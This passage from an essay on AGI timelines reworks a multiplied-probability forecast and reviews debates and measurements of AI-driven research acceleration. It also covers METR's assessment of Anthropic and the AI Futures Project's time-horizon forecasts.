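| A severe depression doesn't | 95% |

The product is 0.4 percent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying any ten probabilities will give low odds. If every condition were 80 percent likely, the result would be 11 percent, and at 90 percent it would be 35 percent. They defend the method by arguing that the steps are necessary and that each estimate takes the earlier ones into account.

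The lowest number, 16 percent, comes from a comparison with the brain. The comparison assumes that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's best guess, and that AGI would probably need computing power within four orders of magnitude of that. Matching 10²⁰ FLOP/s would take about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, which would cost $110,000 an hour at an assumed rent of $5 per chip. Matching Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ would take a quarter of a chip and cost about a dollar an hour. Kimi K3 needs only about 10¹³, so models that do skilled work are far cheaper to run than this estimate implied. Cost could still be a problem because hard tasks can take many agents working at once. According to Patel, the heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers were running up more than $7,000 a day in agent costs by the end of August.

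The first two conditions also look more likely than they did in 2023. The main worry about learning was that many human skills take years of practice with step-by-step feedback. Developers have partly avoided this problem by training on many simulated tasks at once. The 40 percent estimate is therefore too low for skills that can be learned this way, but it may be about right for learning within a particular job, which remains unsolved.

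If we raise the algorithms to 90 percent, learning to 70, cost to 80, and chips and power to 80, and leave the rest alone, the answer becomes 9 percent. If AGI means the ability to do most cognitive work, it doesn't need robots, and removing that condition gives 15 percent. The last five conditions then keep the result low, because they multiply to 38 percent on their own.

Those five are the weakest part of the method, because a delay only matters if it pushes AGI past 2043. A war that delays AGI by five years would do that if AGI were otherwise due in 2040, but not if it were due in 2030. The chance of derailment therefore depends on the timeline that the calculation is supposed to produce. If the chance of avoiding all five is set at 80 percent, the result is about 32 percent. This isn't a forecast, and readers who find these numbers too generous can replace them. But changes that are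 each easy to defend have raised the answer from 0.4 to 32 percent, so the original figure is much less well supported than "<1%" suggests.

The definition explains some of the remaining gap. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders required AGI to be deployed at scale, which slow adoption could delay even after AGI exists. They also expected "stunning advancements" that would fall short of their threshold.

### Whether automated research speeds up research

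Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, has made the best-known case that AI progress won't suddenly accelerate. In a 2025 podcast interview called *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, he and Tamay Besiroglu compared AI with the Industrial Revolution, which brought more horsepower but also changed farming, transport, law, finance and cities, with each change depending on the others. On this view, very smart AI systems will be one part of a transformation that also needs many other changes.

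Erdil has since moved toward earlier dates. His median for full automation is now 2040, 14 years away, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a discussion between Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. The podcast's title in 2025 pointed to about 2055, though the two dates may not refer to the same milestone. Now that one of the leading skeptics of fast timelines gives 2040, it is hard to find anyone who studies this closely and still argues that AGI is decades away.

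Their main disagreement is over a software-only singularity, in which AI improves AI research without more compute or data, the resulting better AI improves it further, and years of progress happen within months. Erdil gives this a 10 to 20 percent chance in the next three years, while Kokotajlo gives it more than 50 percent. Kokotajlo thinks AI will more likely than not fully automate AI research in 2027, and that problems such as inefficient learning will then disappear fairly quickly.

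How much AI can speed up research depends on how much of the work it can't speed up. If experiments take up half the time and AI makes everything else instantaneous, research can go at most twice as fast. If they take up a fifth, the limit is five times as fast.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest thing to an outside measurement of the speed-up. METR staff spent three months inside Anthropic and estimated that its AI progress had become about twice as fast, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

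Other measurements point the same way:

- Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work.
- In a trial described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, with one of two Claude models assigned at random. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, got as far in about 4.4 hours as those with Opus 4.6 did in eight. This was a pilot with a single task.
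- OpenAI published how well 13 of its models predict text from its own code. The error has fallen seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, according to Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Better methods could explain that, but so could larger training runs or training data that looks more like OpenAI's code.

If the share follows an S-shaped curve, its rise from 1 to 26 percent in six months implies that it will pass 90 percent about six months later, in early 2027, but that may be too early because the first quarter of the work was presumably the easiest to hand over. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks of a few days, and set a target of March 2028 for an automated researcher. People at OpenAI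 still choose the priorities and judge which results to pursue, which is the kind of work METR found models to be worst at.

In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, whose model Crox updated, thinks the evidence clearly favors an earlier date for full automation of AI research but is weaker evidence about what happens afterward. A twofold speed-up rules out the strongest versions of the bottleneck argument, in which extra research labor hardly helps without extra compute. It doesn't rule out a bottleneck that appears at a fivefold or tenfold speed-up, which he always considered more plausible.

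Whether the process keeps speeding up depends on how long each round of improvement takes compared with the last. If each doubling of ability takes 80 percent as long as the one before, any number of doublings will take less than five times as long as the first. If each takes 20 percent longer, the tenth takes about five times as long as the first, and progress slows down even with AI doing all the research. Nobody has measured which is closer to the truth, so Erdil's doubt about a sudden takeoff is reasonable. But it is a much weaker reason to think AGI is decades away, because AGI could arrive at the present pace without any takeoff.

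### Dates from time horizons instead of brains

The AI Futures Project uses the same kind of calculation as Cotra did in 2020, but it bases the compute requirement on METR's time horizons instead of the brain. The milestone is an Automated Coder, AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasters choose the horizon such a system would need, estimate from past models how horizons rise with effective compute, and extend that trend to the chosen horizon.

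*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shows how much a forecast depends on the chosen horizon and doubling time. In April, Kokotajlo cut the horizon he thought necessary from three years to one, at 80 percent reliability, because a new model had impressed him. He also cut the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. A simple calculation starts from the three-hour horizon at 80 percent reliability that METR reported in May. Reaching the necessary horizon takes 11 doublings with the old numbers, which gives 2031, and nine with the new ones, which gives 2029. Kokotajlo's own median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. His dates are earlier than those from the simple calculation because his forecast allows growth to speed up.

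Forecasting from time horizons instead of the brain removes the need to guess about synapses, because horizons describe what models can do. But nobody knows which horizon is enough, just as nobody knew which anchor was right. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. If programmers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the gain is 0.5, and they assume that this gain doubles at a steady rate. If it doubled every six months, an invented figure, programmers would work five times as fast after 18 months.

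The group's latest dates are for a more advanced milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI.

| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 50% before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
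| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | probably in 2027 (all the forecasters) |

None of these milestones is AGI, though the group expects rapid progress once AI does the research. The November forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development much.

METR's assessment of Anthropic caused the change in November. If progress is now twice as fast and AI accounts for 80 percent of the speedup on a logarithmic scale, AI alone has made it 2^0.8 ≈ 1.7 times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that this is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. If progress is 1.3 times as fast, the bottom of METR's range, the same formula gives 1.2. A large revision therefore depends on one uncertain estimate, and most of the evidence for that estimate isn't public.

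The group's record suggests adding some time to its forecasts. Its AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, had superintelligence arriving by the end of 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and in July they revised that figure to 75 percent. At 75 percent of the pace, superintelligence would arrive in late 2028.

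Oddly, AI's contribution to research is ahead of the scenario while progress itself is behind. This may just be because the grades run to July and METR's estimate is from October. If the gap persists, it would mean that faster research produces less progress than the model assumes, which is roughly what Erdil expects.
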